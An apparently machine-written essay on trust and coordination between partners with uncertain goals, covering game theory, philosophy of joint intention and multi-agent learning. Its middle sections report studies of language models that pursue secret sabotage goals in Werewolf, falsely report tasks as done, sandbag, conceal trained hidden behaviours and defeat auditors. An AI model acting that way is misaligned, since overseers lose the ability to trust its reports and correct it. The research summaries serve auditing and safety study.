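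Signals can also waste effort. The economist David Autor points out that in Spence's model people may spend more to reveal information than the information is worth. Suppose the planner's credence in a shared goal was already 0.95. Joining immediately would be worth 8.5, and a perfect signal would raise the planner's average result to 9.6, a gain of 1.1. But 95 partners out of 100 would each spend four days on the signal, an average of 3.8 days per partner. If a partner's day is comparable to one unit of the planner's gain, the two sides together would be better off without the signal. Once the planner expects it, though, a partner who skips it looks like a rival, so even partners the planner would otherwise have trusted have to send it.

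### Cooperating to keep a reputation

A selfish partner may cooperate for years if its good reputation brings in more than cheating would. Its long cooperation may therefore be weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems, because the partner may have sacrificed little.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how this can happen even when both players know when the game will end. In each round, two players called Row and Col choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With numbers that fit the paper's conditions, the payoffs to Row and Col, in that order, might be:

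| | Col cooperates | Col defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Since nothing can change that outcome, each should also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Two players who are certain of each other's selfishness therefore never cooperate, though people in experiments often do.

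In the version by Kreps and colleagues, Col thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Row can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Col's previous move. Otherwise Row is selfish. If Row ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, its selfishness becomes common knowledge, and both players defect until the end. A selfish Row that defects while Col cooperates therefore gets at most 1.5 and then nothing. If enough rounds remain, Row gains more by continuing to act like a tit-for-tat player.

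They prove that a selfish Row copies tit for tat with certainty as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) / *q*.

Here *a* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (1.5), *b* is the payoff for cooperating with a defector (−1), and *q* is Col's credence that Row is the tit-for-tat player (0.1). The result is 72, so in a game of 200 rounds a selfish Row cooperates for at least the first 128, after which Col's credence is still 0.1. The formula gives only an upper limit on how many rounds before the end of the game the pretence might stop. A similar formula in the paper, for a Row that is certain to play tit for tat, allows for defections in the last 10 rounds with the same payoffs, when there should be only one. The limit on the number of rounds with a defection does not depend on the length of the game.

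Cooperation of this kind can continue even if it fools nobody. Suppose Col knows that Row is selfish, but Row is not sure that Col knows. Row keeps up the act in the hope that Col believes it, and Col plays along because Col benefits too. Kreps and colleagues extend this to cases where Row knows that Col knows, but Col is not sure that Row knows this, and so on. It is enough that Row's selfishness is not common knowledge.

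Col's doubt, however, is about a policy, tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues obtain a weaker result when the doubt is about what a player wants in each round. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of it, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until near the end. This requires doubt on both sides, because if everyone knows that Row is selfish and only Col's payoffs are uncertain, both players defect throughout. Even with doubt on both sides, there are other equilibria without lasting cooperation.

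The theory has some experimental support. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), which has almost the same title as the original paper, describes experiments that varied whether people could build a reputation and what they believed about their opponents' altruism or irrationality, and their responses strongly supported the prediction. But *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible. If a planner's partner cooperates for a long time, the reason may therefore be a shared goal, a reputation worth protecting, or uncertainty about when the work will end.

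An honest partner and one who only wants to protect a reputation behave differently when cheating would gain them more than a good reputation would, for example near the end of a relationship or when a much larger reward becomes available. Small pilot jobs rarely create that situation.

### Werewolf with a secret change of goal

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied misleading partners by secretly changing the goal of one player in a team. The players were language models playing Werewolf, a game in which everyone has a hidden role. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who try to kill a player every night. The other six side with the village: four ordinary villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. During the day, the players debate for up to eight turns and then vote in secret on whether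 to expel someone. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

In the altered games, one player kept its role and abilities but received a new goal, either to stay alive whichever team won or to make its own team lose. Fauchard and colleagues used four language models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

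With the normal goals, the village won 70.75 per cent of games on average. A player on the village's side who cared only about staying alive reduced this by 13.75 percentage points on average, and by 37 at most. Most of these drops could be chance, because there were only 30 games per condition and only one of the 12 combinations of model and village role showed a drop that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Saboteurs, by contrast, significantly reduced the village's win rate in every role, by as much as 57 points when the saboteur was the Seer.

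The players' private acts changed with their goals. The table shows how often, in per cent, the Doctor used its protection on itself.

| Doctor's goal | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village wins | 5.7 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Stay alive | 38.0 | 70.3 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Village loses | 17.1 | 59.7 | 16.2 | 21.0 |

Saboteurs also voted very differently from loyal players. But other players' votes against them hardly changed, which suggests that nobody had become more suspicious.

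The players' public statements were much less revealing. Fauchard and colleagues used another language model to turn each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same with the private reasoning that the players wrote before speaking. The reasoning fell into distinct groups by the player's goal, except that loyal and self-preserving werewolves were hard to tell apart. The public statements mostly overlapped across goals. How often a player spoke did not indicate its goal either.

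A narrower count, however, found that across the four models, a loyal Seer revealed its role in 36 per cent of its statements, compared with 20 per cent for a self-preserving Seer and 22 per cent for a saboteur. Fauchard and colleagues found these statements by searching for set phrases, so they treat the figures as trends rather than exact rates. An analyst with hundreds of games might be able to use such a trend, but a player in one game hears too few statements to do so.

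The saboteurs' private reasoning also resembled the selfish Row's strategy. In the examples that Fauchard and colleagues read, a Seer would first win trust by reporting genuine findings about the werewolves and later use that trust to accuse innocent villagers, so its early honesty was not evidence of loyalty.

Fauchard and colleagues also asked the players, twice a day, whether anyone was a "rogue" with a goal that did not fit its role. In every setting, the players whose goals were unchanged answered "none" more than 90 per cent of the time. They may have missed clues, or there may have been few to find. They could not see one another's votes or night actions, and the question included no information about how common rogues were, so "none" may often have been a reasonable answer.

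Keeping explicit probabilities might help players use the evidence they have. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a nine-player version of Werewolf in which a layer outside the language model maintains a probability for each player's role. Over 1,080 games, these probabilities contained information useful for decisions, and researchers could inspect them afterwards. But the rules of Werewolf list the possible roles in advance, and none of them involves secretly changing goals.

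### Inspecting the agent

The private reasoning in the Werewolf games revealed the changed goals, which suggests that a planner should look for evidence beyond a partner's words and public acts whenever it can.

The result of a partner's work is the easiest thing to inspect. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. In several cases, the agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Checking the computer exposes the false report, but it cannot by itself show whether the agent was hiding something or was mistaken.

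Researchers can also monitor a language model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while it reasons. This works only if the text reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that this monitoring is less reliable than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An audit combines several methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. In another 2025 experiment, auditors who could only exchange text with the models could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025)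 replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which also uncovered a hidden goal.

Two studies from early 2026 show how much an audit's success depends on the agent being audited. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the AI company Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and gave them to a human auditor along with two harmless models. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. The automated agent's own report and scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost among thousands of others when it summarised them. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and one even wrote in its reasoning that it had a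 hidden goal of sabotage.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the task harder. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of encouraging users to become attached. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

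The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent using the best tool, which had a second model generate many varied prompts. Its average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confession. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but made results slightly worse on models with the more effective training against confession. One reason is that the investigator can ignore or misread good evidence from a tool. In one case, summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator concluded that the model was flattering the user.

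An audit elsewhere could do better or worse than these rates suggest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise notes that results vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it is given, so the auditor's instructions may matter too.

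### Evidence and proof

An audit that finds nothing is evidence of a shared goal, and its strength depends on how often the audit would have caught a rival. Suppose that an audit catches rivals with probability *d* and never accuses a partner who shares the goal. If it finds nothing, the planner's credence rises from 0.6 to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − *d*)).

If an audit catches rivals at the 58.0 per cent success rate of the best AuditBench tool, a partner who passes has a 0.78 probability of not being a rival, and joining has an expected value of 3.4. At the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest models, the probability is 0.66, and the planner should work alone. The comparison is only illustrative, because Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had to identify a behaviour, not say whether a model was a rival. To justify joining, the audit must catch at least 45 per cent of rivals, or about 81 per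 cent for the riskier project, where a rival could do three times as much damage.

Audits can establish a rival goal more easily than a shared one. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent, but could only put it below 50 per cent for the harmless models. A few acts of sabotage that cannot be mistakes are enough to expose a rival, whereas any number of good acts is weaker evidence of a shared goal if a rival would also find them worth performing.

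Documents can help, because they are harder to fake than statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which an agent can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, in which it can withhold information but cannot lie. If, for example, 70 per cent of clinics that care about the children have accounts that prove they gave up money to treat more of them, and no other clinic has such accounts, then a clinic that shows them removes the charity's doubt. If a clinic shows nothing, the charity's credence that it cares should fall from 0.6 to about 0.31, although the clinic may be one of the 30 per cent that never kept the right records. The proof also assumes that no clinic would give up money merely to look generous, but some would if the prospective grant were large enough.

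The same applies to the four days of unpaid preparation. If the planner has established that a rival could gain at most 6 from the project, would lose at least 2 for each day of preparation, and understands its own interests, then it can conclude from the four days that its partner shares its goal for the purpose of joining. This conclusion does not extend to a later project in which a rival could gain 24, because a rival would have been willing to work four days to be considered for that project.

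## Acting together when each must assume the other's goal

The planner may learn from its partner's four days of unpaid preparation that the partner shares its goal, but the partner learns nothing about the planner from this work. If joining alone is as bad as joining a rival, the partner may stay away, in which case the planner should too.

The 100 pairs of representatives who want either flood protection or contracts have this problem. A partner who wants flood protection is just confident enough that the planner shares that goal to join. But a planner who wants flood protection has a credence of only 0.6 that the partner does too, which is too low for the planner to join. The partner can work out that such a planner will stay away, so the partner should stay away too. As a result, neither joins in the 30 pairs where both want flood protection.

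Suppose the planner then happens to see the partner fixing its error late at night, and the planner's credence rises to 0.82. If the partner doesn't know that the planner saw this, it will still expect the planner to stay away. The planner's new confidence doesn't help until the partner learns of it and the planner knows that the partner has.

From here on, the payoffs when the two share a goal are as follows, with the planner's first:

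| | Partner joins | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner joins | 10, 10 | −20, 2 |
| Planner works alone | 2, −20 | 2, 2 |

### Shared intention and joint intention

Two friends walking down a street together may move exactly like two strangers who happen to walk side by side at the same pace. Most philosophers of action say that only the friends share an intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention is.

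Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary intentions. If Ana and Ben share an intention to dance the tango on Saturday, Ana intends that they dance and Ben intends that they dance. Their intentions interlock because each intends the dance to come about partly through the other's intention and through detailed plans that fit together, so that they don't both plan to lead. All of this is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. They may have different reasons for dancing, like the two representatives who voted for the dam.

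This raises a puzzle, because people can intend only what they think their intention will settle. Ana cannot intend to win a lottery, for example. Whether she and Ben dance is partly up to Ben, so it is unclear how she can intend that they dance. Bratman answers that she can if she reasonably believes that Ben intends it too, or will. Alonso thinks this condition is too strict. If Ben is indecisive and hasn't replied to her invitation, Ana lacks good grounds for believing that he will come, but she can buy two tickets and plan her evening on the assumption that he will. For Alonso, a shared intention therefore consists of each person's intention and their reliance on each other, and both must be common knowledge.

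Reciprocal reliance also explains why people who share an intention usually owe each other something. By openly keeping to his intention, Ben strengthens Ana's reliance on him, and she will lose time and money if he doesn't come. Alonso argues that Ben normally has a moral obligation to turn up, to warn her in good time or to make up her losses, though not if, for example, she forced him to agree. Bratman accepts that such obligations usually accompany a shared intention but doesn't think they are part of it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks they are always part of it, even under coercion, and that neither person can cancel the underlying commitment alone.

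On Alonso's view, a clinic that openly let the charity give up its own hall would owe the charity a warning before closing its doors. This obligation gives the charity some protection, but only if the clinic honours it, which is another assumption about what the clinic cares about.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, in *On Acting Together* (1990), set out to define joint intention precisely enough to predict when partners will need to communicate. They show why it isn't enough for each partner to intend to do its part as long as the other does. Suppose Kim is driving ahead of Lee to lead him home until he recognises the way. If Kim realises that she doesn't know where Lee lives, she could speed off without telling him and still meet this condition. If Lee pulls over with engine trouble, Kim may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Even if she wouldn't, Lee may be afraid to pull over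 in case she would.

On their definition, two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they have a common belief that it is not yet achieved and that both want to achieve it. Common belief has the same endless structure as common knowledge, with belief in place of knowledge. The commitment lasts until they have a common belief that the goal is achieved, is impossible or no longer serves a purpose. Until then, each must keep working towards the goal. An agent who privately finds that it is achieved or impossible must instead try to make the other aware of this. Kim may stop leading when she discovers her mistake, but she has to tell Lee. Neither may quit merely because she suspects that the other has quit.

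The definition explains why people say "ready" before lifting a piano and "uh-huh" while listening. These signals maintain the common belief that they are still acting together. Levesque and colleagues also use the definition to explain why contracts usually name something concrete to deliver. Each party must be able to show the other that it has done what it promised.

| Account | What each party thinks about the other | What must be common to both | What each owes the other |
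|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Believes that the other intends the joint action | Knowledge of both intentions | Nothing in itself, though obligations usually arise |
| Alonso | Relies on the other to intend it and to do its part | Knowledge of the intentions and the reliance | To perform, warn or compensate |
| Levesque and colleagues | Believes that the other is pursuing the goal or trying to report on it | Belief in this, and that both began by wanting the goal | To report that the goal is achieved or impossible |

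Alonso places the weakest requirements on what each party thinks of the other, but even he requires the whole arrangement to be common knowledge, which is hard to achieve when the parties doubt each other's goals. Levesque and colleagues accept that if one party to a treaty merely believes that the other thinks it is suspicious, the two are not jointly committed. They also assume, for simplicity, that partners can always reach a common belief about whether the goal is achieved or impossible. This is doubtful whenever messages can get lost.

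### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which game they are playing. Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) describes a similar case, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost.

In a version with the payoffs from the running example, the planner and its partner share a goal with probability 0.8. Only the planner receives a reliable report on whether they do. If they share a goal, their computers automatically exchange messages. The planner's computer emails the partner's, which confirms receipt, then the planner's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability *ε* = 0.01. If the goals clash, the planner's computer sends nothing,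 and anyone who joins gets −20 whatever the other does.

When the two share a goal, an average of 99 messages arrive before one goes missing. Both players then know that they share the goal, both know that both know it, and so on through dozens of levels. But neither will join, for the following reasons:

1. A partner who has received nothing works alone. Either the goals clash, which has probability 0.2, or they match and the first message went missing, which has probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The partner's credence in a shared goal is therefore 0.008/0.208, or about 0.04.
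2. A planner whose first message goes unanswered works alone. Either that message went missing, with probability *ε*, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − *ε*)*ε*. The chance that its own message went missing is *ε*/(*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*ε*), which simplifies to 1/(2 − *ε*), or about 0.503. In that case the partner has received nothing and works alone. The partner therefore joins with a probability of at most 0.497, which makes joining worth at most −5.1.
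3. The same reasoning extends to every later message. Suppose that whoever sends message *n* works alone if it gets no answer. A player who sends message *n* + 1 and gets no answer thinks, with probability 1/(2 − *ε*), that this message went missing. The other player is then still waiting for an answer to message *n* and will work alone. The chance that the other player joins is again below one half, and joining requires at least 22/30.
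4. Step 2 covers the first message and step 3 carries the result from each message to the next, so no number of confirmations leads either player to join.

A more reliable connection does not help, because 1/(2 − *ε*) is above one half for every loss rate above zero. The players could do better with no connection. The partner would then have a credence of 0.8 in a shared goal and would expect 4 from joining, compared with 2 from working alone, so a planner who knew that the goals matched could expect it to join. With the connection, a partner who hears nothing has good reason to think that the goals clash. The planner has to allow for that whenever its first message goes unanswered, the partner has to allow for the planner's caution, and the same reasoning repeats for each further message.

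The failure does not depend on the details of email. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that it persists with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also persist when players can choose whether to communicate. Morris and Shin describe a case where every message arrives but may take slightly longer than expected, and the generals' clocks are not synchronised. Each general waits a little longer to avoid attacking alone, so neither ever attacks.

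### Joining on common *p*-belief

The players can solve the problem by sending fewer messages. Suppose the planner's computer sends one email when the goals match, and the partner's computer does not confirm it. The planner thinks the email has a 0.99 chance of arriving. If a partner who receives it will join, the planner's expected payoff from joining is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. A partner who receives the email can expect the planner to join, and one who receives nothing works alone. The two therefore cooperate in 99 per cent of the cases in which they share a goal. This works for any loss rate up to 8/30, or about 27 per cent, though both players staying away is also an equilibrium.

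We need a weaker notion than common knowledge to explain why one message can do better than ninety-nine. Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed one, common *p*-belief, in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone's credence in it is *p* or higher, everyone's credence that this is so is also *p* or higher, and so on without end.

An equivalent definition avoids the endless list. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least *p*. In the one-email case, this event is the email's arrival. When the email arrives, the partner is certain that it has, the planner believes with probability 0.99 that it has, and both are certain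 that they share a goal. The shared goal is therefore common 0.99-belief. In the long exchange, each further level of belief requires one more message to arrive, so if *p* is at least one half, the shared goal never becomes common *p*-belief.

With the payoffs in the running example, the two agents can both join in equilibrium exactly where their shared goal is common *p*-belief with *p* at least 22/30. If both join in exactly those situations, each thinks it at least 22/30 likely that the other is joining and shares the goal, so joining is worthwhile for both. Conversely, wherever both join in equilibrium, each must think it at least that likely that the other is joining too, so their joining is a *p*-evident event. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, proves this for games in which staying out pays 0 and joining pays 1 − *p* if the other joins too and −*p*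 otherwise. Subtracting 2 from each of the planner's payoffs and dividing by 30 puts the running example in this form.

The definition requires beliefs about what *both* players believe. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that beliefs about each player separately are not enough. In a version of its example, the players' goals match only if a die lands on 1, 2 or 3.

| Player | What the player can tell about the roll |
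|---|---|
| Planner | Whether it is 1 or 2, exactly 3, exactly 4, or 5 or 6 |
| Partner | Whether it is one of 1, 3 and 4, or one of 2, 5 and 6 |

Suppose that both players would join at a credence of 0.6, and the die shows 3. The planner is certain that the goals match. The partner has a credence of 2/3 that they match, and also that the planner believes they match, and so on through every chain of "I believe that you believe that I believe". But the partner should not join, because the planner would join at most on a 3, which the partner thinks only one third likely. If the roll were 4, the planner would know that the goals clashed. If it were 1, the planner would know that they matched, but would stay away because it would give only even odds that the partner thought so.

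The players need less confidence if they both bear the cost when one of them joins alone. Suppose that a player who stays away while the other joins also gets −20. Joining is then better when the chance that the other joins, *q*, satisfies

10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) > −20*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

that is, when *q* exceeds 22/52, or about 0.42. In the electronic mail game, a planner whose first message goes unanswered can still give the partner a chance of 0.497 of joining, so the argument against joining breaks down at step 2. Morris and Shin give a general result for players with a common prior. Under any system of communication, if the goals match with probability 0.99, the match is common 0.42-belief at least 96 per cent of the time, and there is an equilibrium in which both players join whenever it is.

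Common *p*-belief works less well when partners have a continuous range of options. In another example from Morris and Shin, two friends meet every week on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, but each wants to stand only where the other is. The host can see the weather, and the visitor has a forecast that is right 99 per cent of the time.

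Suppose the street is 1,000 metres long and the visitor goes to one end or the other depending on the forecast. Because the forecast may be wrong, the host does best by standing 10 metres short of each end, so the host's two spots are 980 metres apart. The visitor then does best with spots about 960 metres apart, and so on until the distance is zero. Unless the forecast is perfect, the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same place in all weathers. If the friends could choose only the bar or the restaurant, they could not drift towards spots in between. Partners who want to adjust their contributions according to something that only one of them can see may therefore do better to choose between a few fixed amounts.

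### Whether people need so much

In practice, people act together after a few messages. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages were not enough to justify an attack. He also cites several experiments with similar games in which many participants took the risky joint action after a finite number of messages.

Lederman blames the assumption that the players have a common belief in each other's rationality. The argument against joining the attack requires each player to be sure how the other would reason at the previous step, which requires the other to be sure about the step before that. The argument can fail if a player thinks someone along this chain might simply join. He constructs models in which both players are rational, and believe each other to be rational to any chosen finite depth, but attack without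 a common belief that they will.

Suppose the planner thinks there is a 0.9 probability that its partner will join after receiving three messages, without following the argument any further. The planner has sent five messages and received answers to four, so it knows its partner has received at least four. The expected value of joining is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, whether or not the fifth message arrived.

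Lederman accepts that some people in the experiments may not have thought the problem through. But he thinks a general who fully understood the gaps in the other's knowledge could still reasonably conclude that any sensible person would attack after three messages. This seems right, provided the general has grounds for that belief about sensible people. Experiments and ordinary life supply such grounds for human partners, but not for two computer programs that work out their best responses to unlimited depth and know this about each other. Such programs could fail to coordinate where two people would succeed.

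People also often avoid the problem by learning things at the same time. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can choose the risky joint action if messages fail rarely enough. Despite the title, the players may have a high degree of common *p*-belief. If each of the mediator's messages fails independently 1 per cent of the time, a player who receives one thinks it 0.99 likely that the other has too. When both messages arrive, the shared goal is therefore common 0.99-belief. The charity's director and the head of the clinic may get closer to common knowledge by sitting in the same room while a donor praises their common aim than by exchanging letters for a month.

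### Team reasoning

Common knowledge of a shared goal is not enough to establish that the players should join. The planner should join if its partner joins and work alone if its partner works alone. The same holds for the partner, so both joining and both working alone are equilibria. Each player therefore needs some expectation about what the other will do before it can work out its own best action.

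The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach argued that people often ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" In team reasoning, each player works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does its part. The planner and its partner get 10 each if both join and 2 each if both work alone, so a team reasoner joins.

Team reasoning also gives an answer in the electronic mail game. The two players together do best if the planner joins whenever the goals match and the partner joins once it has received one message. Their expected payoffs then total about 16.5, compared with 4 if they never join. Morris and Shin recommend the same rules for generals who can be trusted to follow orders. The rules are hard to follow when the planner gets no confirmation. It is still supposed to join, but if it now asks what is best for itself alone, it will stay away,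 because there is a 0.503 chance that its partner won't join. A team reasoner has to keep asking what is best for the team, and its partner has to expect it to.

A planner who reasons as a member of a team therefore assumes that its partner does so too. Suppose the goals are known to match, and each player reasons as a team member with probability *w* and otherwise works alone. Joining is worth 10*w* − 20(1 − *w*) to a team reasoner, which exceeds 2 only if *w* is above 22/30. Because the payoffs are symmetrical, the threshold is the same if we compare the rules by the pair's total payoff. Team reasoning picks out the better joint plan, but the planner still needs a credence of about 0.73, now that its partner is a team reasoner, because a partner can share the planner's goal completely and still consider only what to do as an individual.

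### "I will if you will"

Partners who doubt each other often make conditional promises. The charity may promise to send staff if the clinic opens, while the clinic promises to open if the charity sends staff. If both act, they keep their promises, but neither breaks its promise if the charity sends nobody and the clinic stays shut. Two partners who share a goal and always keep their promises can therefore still never act.

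Computer scientists face the same kind of circularity in assume-guarantee reasoning, a way of checking a large program piece by piece. They show that each component behaves properly if the others do, then try to conclude that the whole program behaves properly. Whether this follows depends on what the components guarantee.

Suppose two programs control the two doors of an airlock, and both doors start shut. Each program guarantees to keep its own door shut at every step, provided the other door has been shut at all earlier steps. If a door ever opened, there would be a first step when one did. Both doors would have been shut at all earlier steps, so the program that opened its door would have broken its guarantee. The doors therefore stay shut forever as long as both programs keep their guarantees. This argument is an induction over time, and it works because each guarantee depends only on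 earlier steps. If each program guaranteed only to keep its door shut at a given step when the other door was shut at that same step, both doors could open together without either program breaking its guarantee.

Now suppose that each program guarantees to open its door at some point if the other program does. Both doors can stay shut forever without either program violating its guarantee. The induction fails because a program can always open its door later, so there is no first step at which it has broken its guarantee. Computer scientists call a guarantee that nothing bad happens a safety property and a guarantee that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The inductive argument lets circular assumptions establish safety properties but not liveness properties.

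The charity and the clinic can use the safety version to protect cooperation that has already begun. If each promises not to withdraw its staff on any day unless the other has withdrawn on an earlier day, and both have staff in place on the first day, neither will ever withdraw. But to start cooperating, at least one of them must make an unconditional promise. The clinic could promise to open on 3 May whatever happens, and the charity could promise to send staff on 4 May if the clinic opened the day before. If both then did nothing, the clinic would have broken its promise. The clinic risks opening alone, though, so with the payoffs in the running example it should make this promise only if it is at least 22/30 sure that the charity will come.

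## Experiments with unfamiliar partners

The charity and the clinic can exchange promises before they commit themselves, but two rescue robots from different makers may have to start working together without having agreed on anything. Computer scientists use the term ad hoc teamwork for cooperation between agents that have not met, trained together or agreed on conventions. Peter Stone and colleagues proposed the standard test in 2010, according to *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025). A team performs a task, then repeats it with the agent being tested in place of a random member.

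The definition of ad hoc teamwork lets each agent have its own reward, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* reports that the vast majority of work gives the agent and its teammates the same reward. Some formal definitions include a common reward, such as the one in *Shapley Machine* (2025) for teams with several newcomers. According to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), theorists have gradually allowed for more kinds of teammate. In some models, teammates choose their policies from a known set, while in others the policies can change between episodes or within one.

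These extensions concern how a partner behaves. In a kitchen where everyone wants to serve soup, one cook may chop all the onions first while another keeps running to the pot. A newcomer has to adapt to either cook, but doesn't need to question whether that cook wants to serve soup. An agent that does well in such experiments has shown that it can adapt to a partner's style, but it has had no reason to doubt the partner's goal.

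### Partners who may want something else

Max Taylor-Davies, Neil Bramley and Christopher Lucas, who wrote *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, gave the two agents in a pair separate goals. Some goals take one agent and others take two, and the joint goals always pay more. A goal is worthwhile for an agent if it pays that agent and if the agent can achieve it, either alone or with a partner who also wants it:

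worthwhile goals = own goals ∩ (partner's goals ∪ goals achievable alone).

Suppose the agent wants apples and oranges, the partner wants apples and plums, and large fruit takes both of them to pick. Apples of either size and small oranges are then worthwhile for the agent, but large oranges are not, because the partner has no reason to help pick them.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues used two grid tasks. In the reaching task, each corner is worth either 1 or 0 to an agent, which receives that reward only if both agents go there. A tile in the centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. An agent that steps on any of these five tiles cannot leave. In the foraging task, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums, some of which take both agents to collect. The partner might share all of the agent's goals, some of them or none.

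The agent also sees a cue to the partner's goals. For each possible goal, the cue is a number, 1 if the partner wants it and 0 if not, with random noise added. The noise normally has a variance of 0.05, so an observer who rounded each number to 0 or 1 would misread only about one in 80.

An agent in this setting can make three errors:

- It can seek worthless goals, which would pay it nothing even if it achieved them. An agent that wants only apples does this if it picks plums.
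- It can over-collaborate, by pursuing a joint goal that it wants but its partner does not.
- It can under-collaborate, by passing up a joint goal that both of them want.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared five learning methods. PPO is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm with no special means of dealing with partners. LIAM and OMG learn a model of the partner. The new method, GRILL, first learns how to achieve each goal by imitating recordings of other agents, since the way to pick an apple, for example, is the same for everyone. It then learns by trial and error which goal to choose, which depends on what both agents want. A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's actions. The researchers trained each method 20 times on each task and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes for each degree of overlap.

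In the reaching task, no method sought worthless goals. When the partner shared at least one goal, all the methods earned about as much as a comparison program that knew everyone's goals, although they under-collaborated somewhat. When the partner shared no goals, they all over-collaborated by going to corners where the partner would never join them, and PPO chose the right tile less than 30 per cent of the time.

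The payoffs may be a better explanation than a lack of information, since the agents could have read the cue. A corner is worth more than the centre whenever the partner is more than 20 per cent likely to come. An agent that always heads for a corner it wants loses only 0.2 when the partner doesn't share that goal, whereas one that always takes the centre loses 0.8 when the partner does. A learner that can't yet tell the cases apart should therefore favour the corners, and it may then be slow to learn to take the centre when the partner doesn't share its goal.

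The foraging task separated the methods more clearly. PPO, LIAM and OMG made all three errors. GRILL never sought worthless goals and almost never over-collaborated. At every level of overlap, more than 90 per cent of its attempts were at worthwhile goals. It earned more than the three older methods in every case, but under-collaborated slightly more than they did.

A single average can hide these differences, so Taylor-Davies and colleagues also measured how much an agent changed its behaviour to suit its partner. Their measure was the share of the agent's attempts that were at joint goals when the partner shared all its goals, minus the share when the partner shared none. An agent that tried joint goals 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent in the second would score 0.7. An agent that always or never cooperated would score 0. GRILL scored higher than the older methods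 on both tasks.

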